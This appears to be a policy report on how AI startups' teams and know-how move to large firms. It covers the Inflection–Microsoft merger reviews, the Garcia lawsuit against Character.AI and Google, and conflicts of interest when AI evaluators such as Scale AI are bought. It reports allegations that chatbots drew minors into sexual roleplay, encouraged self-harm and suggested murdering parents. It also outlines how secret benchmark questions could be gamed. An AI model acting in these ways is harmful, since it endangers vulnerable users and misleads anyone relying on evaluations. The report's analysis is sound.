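Microsoft argued mainly that the employees had made individual choices. Each had decided to resign and accept a separate offer, no offer depended on how many others accepted, and some people had gone elsewhere. Microsoft said it had taken the licence only so that the recruits could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. It added that Inflection still controlled its own technology and the future of Pi, and that the recruits now worked on Copilot. In Microsoft's view, the recruits were factors of production, much like any other skilled workers on the market.

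The CMA disagreed. It reasoned that AI products go out of date quickly and that a chatbot loses its value unless people with the right expertise keep developing it, so the development team is the core of the business. Microsoft had obtained nearly all of Inflection's team at once, along with its established projects, shared know-how and ways of working. The team could start on Microsoft's products immediately, and the CMA found that it had continued at least Inflection's consumer work there. Microsoft would not have gained this benefit by hiring the same number of people who had never worked together.

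The regulator considered the team and its know-how sufficient by themselves. The licence strengthened the finding because it let Microsoft use all the relevant technology, in addition to hiring the people who understood it. The separate resignations did not change the economic reality. Microsoft had obtained the waiver before making its offers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the employees changed jobs independently in the same month.

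The deal met the size test even though Inflection was a small startup. Inflection's British revenue was too low for the turnover test, so the CMA used the alternative, which requires the companies to have a combined share of at least 25 percent of some category of goods or services and the deal to increase that share. The CMA chose visits to chatbot websites in Britain in February 2024. It counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's, reasoning that Microsoft's investment had given it material influence over OpenAI's policy. This made the combined share 60 to 70 percent, of which Pi, Inflection's chatbot, contributed 0 to 5 percentage points. ChatGPT probably accounted for most of the total, so a buyer without a partner like OpenAI might have hired the same team without meeting the test.

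On 4 September 2024 the CMA found that it had jurisdiction and cleared the deal in the same decision. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was only the tenth largest of those the CMA assessed, and its share was not growing. Inflection had promoted Pi's emotional intelligence as its distinguishing feature, but rivals thought they could copy any feature that proved popular, and potential business customers saw nothing distinctive about Inflection. Microsoft's internal documents did not show it monitoring Inflection closely or reacting to its products. The CMA therefore concluded that losing Inflection as a competitor would not substantially reduce competition.

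The law firm Weil notes that the CMA had not considered hiring deals of this kind in practice before. In its decision, the CMA accepted that a company's know-how can leave while the company stays, and it treated the staff as the business. The White House and Seoul commitments had no such rule about staff, so they remained with the legal entity that had signed them. The CMA's test concerns only competition, so the regulator had no mandate to fix this. By the time of its decision, the hired staff had been at Microsoft for more than five months.

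### Germany and the EU: a merger they could not review

Germany's Bundeskartellamt reached the same view of the deal but could not act on it. Its *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) describes the hiring of almost the entire workforce, together with the terms on financing and intellectual property, as a de facto takeover and therefore a merger under German law.

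Germany also has two size tests. The first is based on turnover. According to Clifford Chance (2024), the authority presumably used all of Inflection's turnover, since it thought the staff and agreements made up the company's entire competitive potential. That turnover was too low. The second test is meant for young companies that are expensive but earn little. It requires a price above €400 million and substantial operations by the target in Germany. The authority found that the price was high enough, but Pi had too few German users, and the authority closed the case in November 2024.

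Its president, Andreas Mundt, has since proposed lowering the price threshold to €300 million and counting a company's potential or future operations in Germany, according to the law firm Noerr. The second change would matter more for a deal like this one, which already exceeded the existing threshold.

The European Commission also considered the deal a merger, or a "concentration" in EU law. In its view, Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in the markets for foundation models and chatbots, while Inflection had announced that it was moving into a different business. The deal was below the EU's size thresholds, so the Commission relied on Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets member states ask it to examine a smaller merger that affects trade between them and threatens competition on their territory. Seven member states made such a request.

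On 3 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice closed this route in a case about gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, a developer of cancer tests. The court held that a member state cannot refer a merger to the Commission if its own law gives it no power to review that merger. All seven states withdrew their requests, and on 18 September, one day before its deadline, the Commission announced that it would take no decision, because it had lost the power to examine the deal between Microsoft and Inflection.

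The judgment also limits the Commission's current effort, reported by Torys, to encourage such referrals, because only states that can review a hiring deal themselves can refer one. National powers have become more important as a result. The Dutch competition authority, ACM, wants a new power over deals below the notification thresholds. An American buyer's chance of facing a European review may therefore depend on which countries the startup's users live in and what those countries' laws allow.

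### How long hired know-how stays

The CMA's reasoning assumes that a team's know-how is valuable because the team keeps working together. Daniel Kim's *Organizational Mismatch* (2020) found that about a third of acquired startup workers leave within a year, compared with 12 percent of regular hires, which gives some idea of how often acquired teams break up. Kim used US Census Bureau records of when people join and leave employers. The final sample had 230,000 workers from high-tech companies less than ten years old and 1.6 million regular hires.

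Comparing the two groups directly could mislead, because startups may employ younger or better-paid people who change jobs more often anyway. Kim therefore matched acquired workers with people of the same gender and similar age and pay who joined the same buyer in the same year. The gap in departure rates narrowed after the first year, which suggests that people who dislike a new employer find out fairly quickly. High earners were especially likely to leave, presumably because they had better offers elsewhere.

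Buyers probably lost more than these figures suggest. Kim counted only people who worked for the buyer for at least two quarters, which excluded about a tenth of the acquired workers. The main analysis also left out the founders and earliest employees, who often know the most about why the product works as it does, though including them did not change the overall pattern.

Kim (2024), in *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, found that the gap in turnover between acquired workers and regular hires was smaller when the founders stayed, when the acquired workers had been at the startup for longer, and when the buyer kept the startup as a separate unit. DeepMind fitted this description for much of its time under Google. Inflection founders Suleyman and Simonyan also moved with their team, becoming chief executive and chief scientist of a new division called Microsoft AI. But Inflection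 was only two years old, so none of its staff had the long tenure that Kim linked to a smaller gap.

Inflection's staff accepted individual offers, which makes them more like Kim's ordinary recruits than the acquired workers. So their departure rate at Microsoft may well have been below a third. Unlike ordinary recruits, they also arrived with their colleagues and managers.

The research cannot show how long AI safety staff stay. The records are old and contain no job titles, so safety testers can't be distinguished from sales managers. They also don't separate resignations from dismissals. A buyer that closes a startup's testing team because it already has one would produce the same numbers as a buyer whose new testers quit in protest, though the two cases call for different remedies.

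Being on the payroll is also a poor measure of whether a person's safety knowledge is still in use. An employee who stays for five years but moves to advertising counts as retained, and one who leaves after ten months may already have documented every test and the reason for it. The figures also cover only the buyer. Inflection lost nearly its whole team at once, and its contractual access to some of them ended with the transition period.

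## Google and Character.AI: who is liable after the founders and a licence move

On 2 August 2024, less than five months after Microsoft hired Inflection's team, Google made a similar deal with Character.AI, a Californian startup whose users chat with AI versions of fictional characters, celebrities and invented people. Both companies were American, so the deal did not cross a border. A 14-year-old user in Florida had killed himself that February, and his mother later sued the startup, its two founders and Google. Her case led to a detailed ruling on when a large firm may be liable for the product of a startup whose founders it has hired.

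### What moved and what stayed

The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google and brought some of the research team with them. Cai (2024) reported in *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal* that Google also received a non-exclusive licence to the startup's language models. The reported price was $2.7 billion. Some of this presumably went to shareholders, since Bloomberg's *Character.AI Co-Founders Hired by Google in Licensing Deal* (2024) mentions a buyout of existing investors. Google also gave up a convertible note (a loan that can turn into shares) that it had held since 2023.

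Character.AI lost its founders and some of its researchers but kept its app, users, models and most of its staff, so it could carry on with the same product. Inflection, by contrast, had lost nearly everybody. Character.AI's general counsel, Dominic Perella, became interim chief executive, according to The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI*. Public accounts of the deal don't cover safety staff or test results, so it is not known whether either went to Google.

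By January 2026 Shazeer was co-leading work on Gemini and De Freitas was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, Fortune (2026) reported.

### The chatbot Google would not release

Shazeer and De Freitas had already built one chatbot at Google. The fullest account of that period is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida that summarises the allegations of the mother, Megan Garcia. The defendants disputed much of her account, and it was never tested at trial.

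In Garcia's account, the two engineers developed LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation, and asked in 2021 to release it to the public. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some of its employees had warned that users might read too much into a chatbot's words, because people tend to assume that there is a person behind a sentence who is accountable for it. Google still encouraged the pair to stay and keep developing the technology. They began work on their startup while employed at Google, left in November 2021, and launched Character.AI about a year later.

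In May 2023 Character.AI signed up for Google's cloud services, which gave it the specialised chips it needed to run its models. Google received the convertible note in exchange. Around the same time, the startup raised $193 million and released a phone app.

If this is right, Google's safety review worked inside the company, but the founders got round it by resigning. They took with them the skill to build such a chatbot and the knowledge of why Google had thought it too risky to release. Google later supplied computing power for a product much like the one it had turned down.

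### What Garcia alleged

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, downloaded the app in April 2023. He talked mostly to chatbots playing characters from *Game of Thrones*, in conversations that became romantic and sexual. Over the following months he withdrew from his family and quit his school basketball team. His parents sent him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. He died on 28 February 2024, moments after a last exchange with one of the characters.

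Garcia sued in October 2024, two months after Google's deal. She argued that the app was defective because it did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems and could not screen out indecent content. She also alleged that it gave its characters human mannerisms and that many of them insisted they were real people. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and wrongful death.

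The court ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in May 2025. At this stage, an American judge assumes that the facts the plaintiff alleges are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. The court dismissed Garcia's claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the conduct had not been directed at her, and allowed all her other claims to proceed.

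The defendants had argued that strict product liability did not apply to Character.AI because it was a service, and that the constitutional right to free speech protected its output. The judge decided that the app counted as a product so far as the harm came from its design rather than from the ideas expressed in it. The judge rejected the free-speech argument for the time being because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech.

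### Three theories that reached Google

Garcia would have struggled to show that Google had inherited Character.AI's liabilities under the successor rules, because the startup still existed and ran the app. None of the theories in the ruling required her to show this, because each concerned something Google itself had allegedly done or received.

One theory treated Google as the supplier of a component. In Florida, a component's maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial role in building it into the finished product and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that engineers had invented and first built the startup's underlying model at Google. The judge noted that this would not be enough if she only meant that Character.AI used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google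 had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. The judge found these allegations sufficient when taken together. The alleged defect was the model's humanlike manner, which Google employees had worried about in 2021.

Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting the startup's wrongdoing, which required her to allege that Google actually knew about it and gave substantial help. A company is not liable merely because it should have known or provided routine business services. To show knowledge, Garcia pointed to internal Google research on the dangers of LaMDA. The judge distinguished the case from a 2023 Supreme Court case in which Twitter had given ISIS the same service as everybody else, because Google had allegedly tailored its cloud services to the startup's needs.

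The last theory, unjust enrichment, applies when a defendant unfairly keeps a benefit. Setzer had paid $9.99 a month for the premium version of the app and had given it a great deal of personal data. Garcia argued that Google benefited by gaining access to models trained on such data. The judge rejected this argument because Florida law requires the benefit to pass directly from the plaintiff to the defendant. The claim survived only because Garcia also alleged that Google had access to the user data itself, including her son's. The judge acknowledged that the evidence might disprove this.

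The negligence claims went ahead too, although the judge discussed the defendants as a group there and paid little separate attention to Google.

The deal itself contributed little to Google's exposure. Setzer died five months before Google took the licence. The component and aiding theories relied on LaMDA, the safety research and the cloud contract, so Garcia could have made both arguments even if Google had never rehired anyone. The judge rejected the argument that depended most on what Google received under the licence, which was access to the trained models.

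A claimant would therefore have little to accuse a buyer of if the buyer licensed a model after the injury and had no earlier connection to the startup, such as funding it or supplying its technology. The buyer would still be responsible for any product it built with the model.

### Google's defence

Google argued that it did not make or distribute Character.AI, that the app contained none of its proprietary parts, and that it was only an investor and service provider. It denied knowing of any wrongdoing. It also pointed out that it held only a licence and had no ownership stake, according to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*. After the ruling, a spokesperson told Law360 (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*) that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that Google had not created, designed or managed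 any part of the app.

These arguments might well have done better at a later stage. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, observed that the judge could not consider evidence about how Google tried to correct the problems after 2021 or what the startup changed in its own version. If Google believed that either company had dealt with the risk, it may not have had the "actual knowledge" that aiding and abetting requires. LaMDA and Character.AI's model were also different systems, so Google could have known about a danger in one without knowing that the other had it.

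The component theory would have depended on whether any of Google's own models or code ended up in the app. If none did, Garcia would have had only the cloud contract to rely on, and renting out chips is a weak basis for calling a company a manufacturer. Her lawyer, Matt Bergman, nevertheless told Law360 that it was historic for a supplier of digital infrastructure to face this kind of liability.

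"Entirely separate" accurately describes the two companies' ownership, but it is harder to accept as a description of their history. Google had employed Character.AI's founders, supplied their chips, held a note that could have converted into shares, and then paid billions to get the founders back. Still, a close commercial relationship does not prove that Google helped to design a dangerous app.

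Google's researchers had studied and written about how a chatbot might hurt people, and their work became some of the best evidence against the company. Google would have been safer from the aiding claim if the research had never been done, but under the duty to warn, ignorance gives a company only limited protection.

### Could a Florida court reach the founders?

Shazeer and De Freitas did not live in Florida and argued that its courts had no power over them. Garcia conceded that neither Florida's statute on out-of-state defendants nor the constitutional rules of due process gave the court that power directly. She relied instead on an exception for shareholders whose company is merely their "alter ego", since the startup was subject to the court's jurisdiction.

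This narrow exception applies only if the shareholders dominated the company so completely that it had no real existence of its own, used it fraudulently or for some other improper purpose, and caused the injury through that misuse. Founding, owning and running a company is not enough, since people form companies largely to limit their personal liability.

Garcia never used the phrase "alter ego" in her complaint, but she alleged that the founders personally wrote much of the model's code, directed the staff, and set up the company to bypass Google's safety rules while protecting Google's brand. She also alleged that they then returned to Google in a deal that left behind "a shell of a company". The judge thought these allegations could conceivably support the exception. She denied the founders' motion for now and gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on whether the court had jurisdiction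 over them, after which they could raise the objection again.

This was the only point on which the hiring deal hurt the people who made it, because Garcia could present their return to Google as the last step in a plan. But calling Character.AI a "shell" in 2024 was an exaggeration, because most of its staff had stayed and millions of people were using the app.

All this effort concerned two people elsewhere in the same country. Garcia could have sued them in their home state instead, and American states must generally enforce each other's court judgments. A plaintiff suing a founder who has joined a buyer abroad has neither advantage. They would have to deliver court papers under that country's rules, might be unable to compel the founder to hand over documents, and would need to persuade a foreign court to enforce any award. Suing in the founder's new country would avoid some of these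 problems but would mean paying to litigate in an unfamiliar legal system.

### The settlements

The case ended before a jury could hear it. Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that a court filing of 7 January 2026 showed Garcia had reached an agreement with Character.AI, both founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases, brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. In one of them, a chatbot had allegedly suggested to a 17-year-old that murdering his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time.

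The court documents did not disclose the settlement terms, which judges still had to approve (Associated Press, 2026). The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

It is not publicly known how the defendants divided the cost, or whether Google paid anything. No court decided whether Google's technology was in the app, what Google knew, or whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. Other plaintiffs can cite the May 2025 ruling, but it came from a trial court and does not bind other judges. The ruling did not find Google liable, but it shows that a firm in Google's position may have to defend itself past the first stage of a lawsuit, which is expensive and exposes its internal documents.

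### The states turn to the company that stayed behind

The day after the Garcia filing, Kentucky sued Character.AI in the first chatbot-harm case brought by an American state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies* names the company, Shazeer and De Freitas as defendants, but not Google.

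In October Kentucky released an unredacted version of its complaint, which Horwitz (2026) describes in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. The state alleges that chatbots encouraged self-harm and starvation in conversations during 2025. The circumstances of those chats are unclear. Google again denied any role in developing the products. The founders had left the company by the time of the chats, so they could reasonably argue that others were responsible for what the chatbots did. Kentucky might reply that the faults dated back to the founders' design.

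Character.AI tightened its safeguards after they left. Until August 2024 the app was rated suitable for children aged twelve and over. The company announced safety updates after news of Garcia's lawsuit, and by early 2026 it had banned minors from its chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. The remaining staff could evidently change the product, though if Kentucky's allegations are true, the early updates did not work well enough. The lawsuits probably influenced these changes more than Google's deal did.

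According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a coalition of 40 attorneys general considers Character.AI's limits on minors incomplete. The coalition also objects that the limits are voluntary, so a future buyer could reverse them.

### A second sale, in bankruptcy

The attorneys general were worried about a buyer because Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* that the company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The company held an auction and named the winners on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a newly formed company, would pay more than $32 million for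 the app, the brand, the AI models and other assets. Disney would pay $20 million for assets including a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology. Together, the bids equal about 2 percent of the reported value of Google's deal.

Character.AI at first tried to keep the main buyer's backer secret. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reported that the judge made the company reveal that it was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

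The buyer would also receive users' chat histories. Forty-two attorneys general opposed the plan in November, when it covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million held by registered minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Character.AI now says the buyer will not receive accounts of users under 18. This presumably can't protect children who gave a false age, and Garcia had complained that the app did not check ages.

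Smirks and Pangs has promised to maintain the platform's safety and privacy standards, but only a term in the contract or the court's order would bind it. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's draft contract contained none of the nine conditions the states requested. The bankruptcy judge could still add some at the hearing on 7 and 8 December.

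The sale would also affect people who were injured before it. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI said it had asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. An order on those terms can block claims against the buyer, even those that successor-liability exceptions would allow after an ordinary asset purchase. American courts have sometimes refused to apply such orders to people who had no proper notice of the sale, and the buyer would still be responsible for harm that the chatbots cause under its management. But most people injured before the sale would have to claim against what is left of the bankrupt company, alongside its other creditors. For them, a direct claim against Google or the founders may be the only one worth much money, and they would have to prove the facts that the settlements left untested.

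## Scale AI and other testing firms: evaluation work after the evaluator is bought

The startups discussed so far mostly tested their own products. Other startups test models or applications built by others, and their customers may compete with whoever buys them. The largest deal involving such a startup was for a stake in Scale AI, a San Francisco company that sells human-labelled training data to AI developers and runs a laboratory that evaluates their models. In June 2025 Meta, which develops its own models, paid about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale and hired its founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Both companies are American, so the ownership did not cross a border, but Scale has since signed evaluation agreements with government bodies in South Korea and Singapore.

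### A laboratory that ranked its own customers

Scale AI signed the White House commitments in September 2023, two months after Inflection and Microsoft. Its *SEAL* (2023) announced the company's Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL) that November. In May 2024 the lab began publishing leaderboards, which rank models by test scores. Scale AI's *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) advertised "curated private datasets that can't be gamed".

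Keeping test questions secret is meant to stop models from scoring well from memory. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, so a published question may end up in the training data along with its answer. A secret question remains a fair test only while nobody who trains models has it.

*Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests* describes the first four leaderboards, which covered coding, Spanish, following detailed instructions and fifth-grade maths. They ranked 11 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. These leaderboards tested ability, but SEAL also worked on safety. It helped create WMDP, which measures whether a model knows things that could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, and BrowserArt, which checks how models misbehave when they control a web browser. Separately, Scale AI sells a red-teaming service that uses its own unpublished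 sets of hostile prompts.

In February 2025 the US government's AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop. Scale said the institute and its SEAL lab would develop tests together, which might cover maths, reasoning and coding. It said a developer of any size could then have Scale run the tests, and could choose whether to share the results with the institute and its counterparts abroad. Scale argued that this would save governments from building expensive testing operations of their own. Participation was voluntary, so the scheme depended on developers being willing to show Scale a model before its release.

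Scale was never fully independent of the companies it ranked. It sold training data to several of them, and Meta had been a customer since 2019. But a tester largely owned by one competitor has more reason to favour that company than a tester that earns money from all of them.

### How a conflict arises without a leak

Suppose a developer sends a tester a model it plans to release in two months. The tester learns what the model can do, which attacks get past its safeguards and roughly when it will come out. If the tester also supplies training data, it knows which skills the developer is paying to improve. A competitor would find all of this useful, and someone at the testing firm could pass on much of it in a short conversation.

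Secret test questions create a different risk. A developer that obtained them could train its next model on them, or just practise on very similar questions, and the model would rise in the rankings without being any better. (The secrecy is imperfect anyway. When a developer runs its model on its own servers, it can record the questions as they come in. It still wouldn't have the answer key, the scoring rules or next year's questions.)

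The owner's interests can also affect the results even when nobody passes on any information. Evaluators choose which abilities to test, how to score a half-right answer, and whether a surprising failure needs another week of checking before publication. An evaluator might make these choices honestly, leave them undocumented as test makers usually do, and still be a little slower to publish bad news about the company that owns half the business. An outsider would struggle to tell this delay from ordinary caution.

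Rival developers can stop sending unreleased models to a competitor's affiliate without proving any of this. Sharing them carries an obvious risk and, under a voluntary scheme, brings little benefit. The tester can still examine models after release, because anyone can pay to use them, but by then the public is using them too. A conflict of interest therefore does the most damage to testing before release, when a developer can still fix a dangerous fault easily.

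### Who went to Meta

Meta's stake carried no voting rights, and only a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees were expected to move to Meta, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Scale therefore kept its contracts, test sets and most of its staff. Wilson Sonsini (2025), Scale's law firm, put the investment at $14.35 billion and said that Wang would keep his seat on Scale's board. Some journalists thought Meta had structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny, though a source quoted by Semafor pointed out that American regulators can review deals that don't give the buyer control.

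The few who left included important safety staff. Meta recruited heavily from Scale for its own safety and evaluations team, and at least six Scale researchers announced they were moving there, according to Business Insider's *Meta raids Google DeepMind and Scale AI for its all-star superintelligence team*. Scale replied that only a small number of people had moved as part of the deal and that its research team was growing.

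Summer Yue, one of those who moved, had been Scale's director of research and had spoken for the company when it announced the agreement with the AI Safety Institute. Fortune (2026) reported that by early 2026 she was Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research". So she was still working on safety, but for one developer instead of many.

She and her colleagues had presumably seen some of SEAL's private questions and its results for rival models. They would normally still owe Scale a duty of confidentiality, and nothing public suggests any of them broke it. Even so, a researcher who knows which kinds of attack worked on a competitor's model can't forget them when designing a test for Meta's. Wang, who had run Scale since its founding and knew what its customers were buying, became Meta's chief AI officer.

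### Which developers pulled back

Google, reportedly Scale's largest customer, had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025 but was soon talking to Scale's competitors about taking over the work, according to a Reuters report summarised in heise online's *After Meta entry*. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI were also looking to pull back.

OpenAI's finance chief first said that the company would go on working with Scale, but within a week Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, reported that OpenAI was ending the relationship. Meta's purchase can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI had reportedly decided several months earlier to reduce the work, and Scale met only a small fraction of OpenAI's needs.

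These reports concern training data and do not show whether Google or OpenAI had been giving Scale unreleased models to evaluate, or whether they stopped. But a company that no longer trusts Scale with its training plans would probably not give it an unreleased model.

The break was also less complete than it looked in June 2025. Faisal (2026) writes in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* that several old customers had "paused" their business. In December 2026 Scale laid off dozens of people from the team that helps leading laboratories refine and evaluate their models, and Faisal names OpenAI and Google among that team's clients. If that is accurate, some of the work either continued or resumed.

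About a month after the deal, Scale cut roughly 14 percent of its workforce. Its interim chief executive, Jason Droege, described a move towards applications and services, with a focus on government (Axios, *Scale AI's Jason Droege*, 2025). His successor, Francis deSouza, came from Google's cloud business in August 2026. The applications business was then on course to overtake the data business within 18 months, according to Dina's *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (2026). This shift could make Scale a more neutral judge, since it would depend less on selling data to the laboratories it ranks, but it could equally give the company less commercial reason to pay for the ranking.

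### The leaderboards and the government work

Scale kept its leaderboards after the deal. In September 2025 it added SEAL Showdown, which ranks models by the votes of unpaid users in more than 100 countries (Bloomberg, *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025). Votes measure which answers people like, not whether an expert would find them correct or safe. The company's research site, Scale Labs, also has tests of coding agents and a category of safety benchmarks.

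In one 2026 version of Scale AI's Showdown ranking, the top five models all came from Anthropic and OpenAI. This is some evidence against open bias, since a tester that crudely favoured its part-owner, Meta, would be unlikely to publish that result. It is weaker evidence about the choice of tests or what Meta's staff know about the private tests, and the ranking covers models that were already on sale.

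The fate of Scale's agreement with the US AI Safety Institute is less clear. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its priorities. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements that let the government itself evaluate developers' models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Scale had offered to spare the government this work. The public record does not show how many developers used the agreement with Scale, or whether CAISI has formally ended it. There is also no evidence that officials moved away from Scale because of Meta, and the change of administration would explain such a move at least as well.

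Foreign governments kept working with Scale after the deal. In October 2025 Scale announced a memorandum of understanding with South Korea's AI Safety Institute (Scale AI, 2025). *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) presents the first product of a similar agreement with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. The benchmark tests 19 models on 1,860 legal scenarios under Singapore law, partly to see whether a model recognises that it lacks a fact it needs. Both governments knew, or could easily have known, who owned 49 percent of Scale. The risk of a conflict of interest is modest for a benchmark on Singapore law, but testing whether an unreleased model can help with a cyberattack would be far more sensitive.

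### Which safeguards Scale announced

Six days after the deal, Scale told worried customers that it remained independent and would not merge its operations with Meta's (Lennon and Levinson, *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, 2025). Droege repeated in July that Meta had "no preferential access" to anything (Bloomberg, *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal*, 2025).

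The table compares the safeguards available to a testing firm with those in Scale's June statement. Customers' private contracts may contain more.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | Scale's June 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall between tester and owner | The owner reading rivals' results or the secret questions | Meta gets no access to internal systems or customers' confidential information |
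| Recusal of people with a conflict | A director learning about, or deciding on, work for a rival | Promised in general terms; Wang stays out of daily management and customer operations |
| Separate storage and outside security checks | Careless mixing of files, and break-ins | Already in place, according to Scale |
| Deletion of former customers' files | A leak, or a change of policy, years later | Not mentioned |
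| Open publication of tests and scoring | Hidden bias in the questions or the marking | Not mentioned |
| Customer's right to leave if the owner changes | Being tied to a tester that a rival has bought | Not mentioned |

The firewall is the most useful of Scale's promises, but it can't cover what former staff remember. Recusal can't keep everything from Wang either, because he has to know roughly what a board discussion is about before he can leave the room. Even learning that Scale is discussing a large new testing contract with a particular rival may be valuable. The security certificates that Scale cites, such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, concern how a company protects information and were not designed to detect a tester that favors its owner.

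Deletion would have been easy to add. A departing developer could ask Scale to destroy the developer's old results and certify their destruction, though Scale might need to keep some records for legal reasons.

Publishing the test questions lets anyone rerun the test and catch a biased tester, but it also lets developers train on them. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and a sample of the questions, and to have a second organisation hold the rest and repeat some of the scoring.

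A customer's right to leave after a change of ownership is useful only if the contract defines that change well. Commercial contracts often define a "change of control" as the sale of more than half of a company's voting shares. Meta bought a 49 percent non-voting stake in Scale AI, so such a clause might never have applied, although customers clearly thought something important had changed. A testing contract would do better to name the events that worry the customer, such as a competitor acquiring a stake above 10 percent or hiring the tester's chief executive.

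If a rival's results leaked, the rival could sue Scale for breach of contract, and Meta for misappropriating trade secrets if Meta's staff knowingly used the information. But the rival would first have to discover the leak. Members of the public who relied on a distorted test would probably have no contract to sue under.

### Other buyers, other borders

Scale at least kept a testing business running for outside customers, as it had promised, while the London startup Humanloop shut its platform down. Humanloop's software let companies compare prompts, score a model's answers and monitor an AI application in use. In August 2025 Anthropic hired its three founders and about a dozen engineers and researchers, but said it had not bought the company's assets or intellectual property. Customers had to export their prompts and test records before the platform closed that September.

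The know-how moved from Humanloop, a British company, to Anthropic, an American one, but Britain's investment-screening law covers acquisitions of companies or assets, and Anthropic said it had acquired neither. The CMA could have treated the team as an enterprise, as it did with Inflection's, but the deal would probably have failed the size tests because Humanloop was so small. Losing Humanloop was mostly an inconvenience for its customers, because other firms sell similar tools and Humanloop did not publish independent assessments of models.

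OpenAI took a different approach with Promptfoo, an American maker of red-teaming and evaluation software that it agreed to buy in March 2026. It planned to bring in the team and build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. Promptfoo's best-known tool is open source, and the founders said it would stay open, continue to work with other developers' models and keep its existing customers. The open-source tool runs on the user's own machine, so test results can stay there. If OpenAI neglected the tool or made it favour its own models, outsiders could copy the code and maintain their own version. Paying customers who store results with Promptfoo face more risk, because those records can show how a product built on Claude or Gemini fails. It is not publicly clear how OpenAI keeps these records separate from its own model teams.

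Two of the buyers do not compete with the leading model developers. In September 2025 the Israeli security company Check Point agreed to buy Lakera, a Zurich startup whose products test AI applications by attacking them before launch and filter hostile prompts afterwards. Lakera also runs Gandalf, an online game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. Players have made tens of millions of attempts, which gave Lakera an unusually large record of how people attack language models. The purchase included that record and the staff. Check Point said it would build a centre for AI security around the Zurich team and add Lakera's products to its security platform. Existing users could therefore expect the tools to remain available, but increasingly as part of a larger package.

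Switzerland had no general system for screening foreign investment at the time, so Swiss officials had no obvious occasion to ask who would control the attack data. Check Point has little reason to protect a particular model developer. It would more likely be biased toward overstating risks, because it sells protection and benefits when tests make AI applications look dangerous.

Accenture, a consultancy headquartered in Ireland, announced in January 2026 that it would buy Faculty, a British AI firm with more than 400 staff. Faculty mostly builds AI systems for businesses and public bodies, but it had also done safety work for Britain's AI Safety Institute. Its chief executive, Marc Warner, was to become Accenture's chief technology officer, and Accenture planned to offer Faculty's decision-making software to its own clients. Faculty works in AI and defence, so the sale probably required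 notice to the British government under the screening law passed after DeepMind was sold. Public accounts mostly cover the consulting business and include little about what will happen to Faculty's safety testers or the results they hold.

Accenture doesn't train leading models, but it has partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic and earns fees for installing their products. Accenture, which owns Faculty, could lose business if Faculty published a harsh report about one of those products. This conflict of interest is milder than Meta's, and it will be easy to overlook because people don't think of Accenture as an AI developer.

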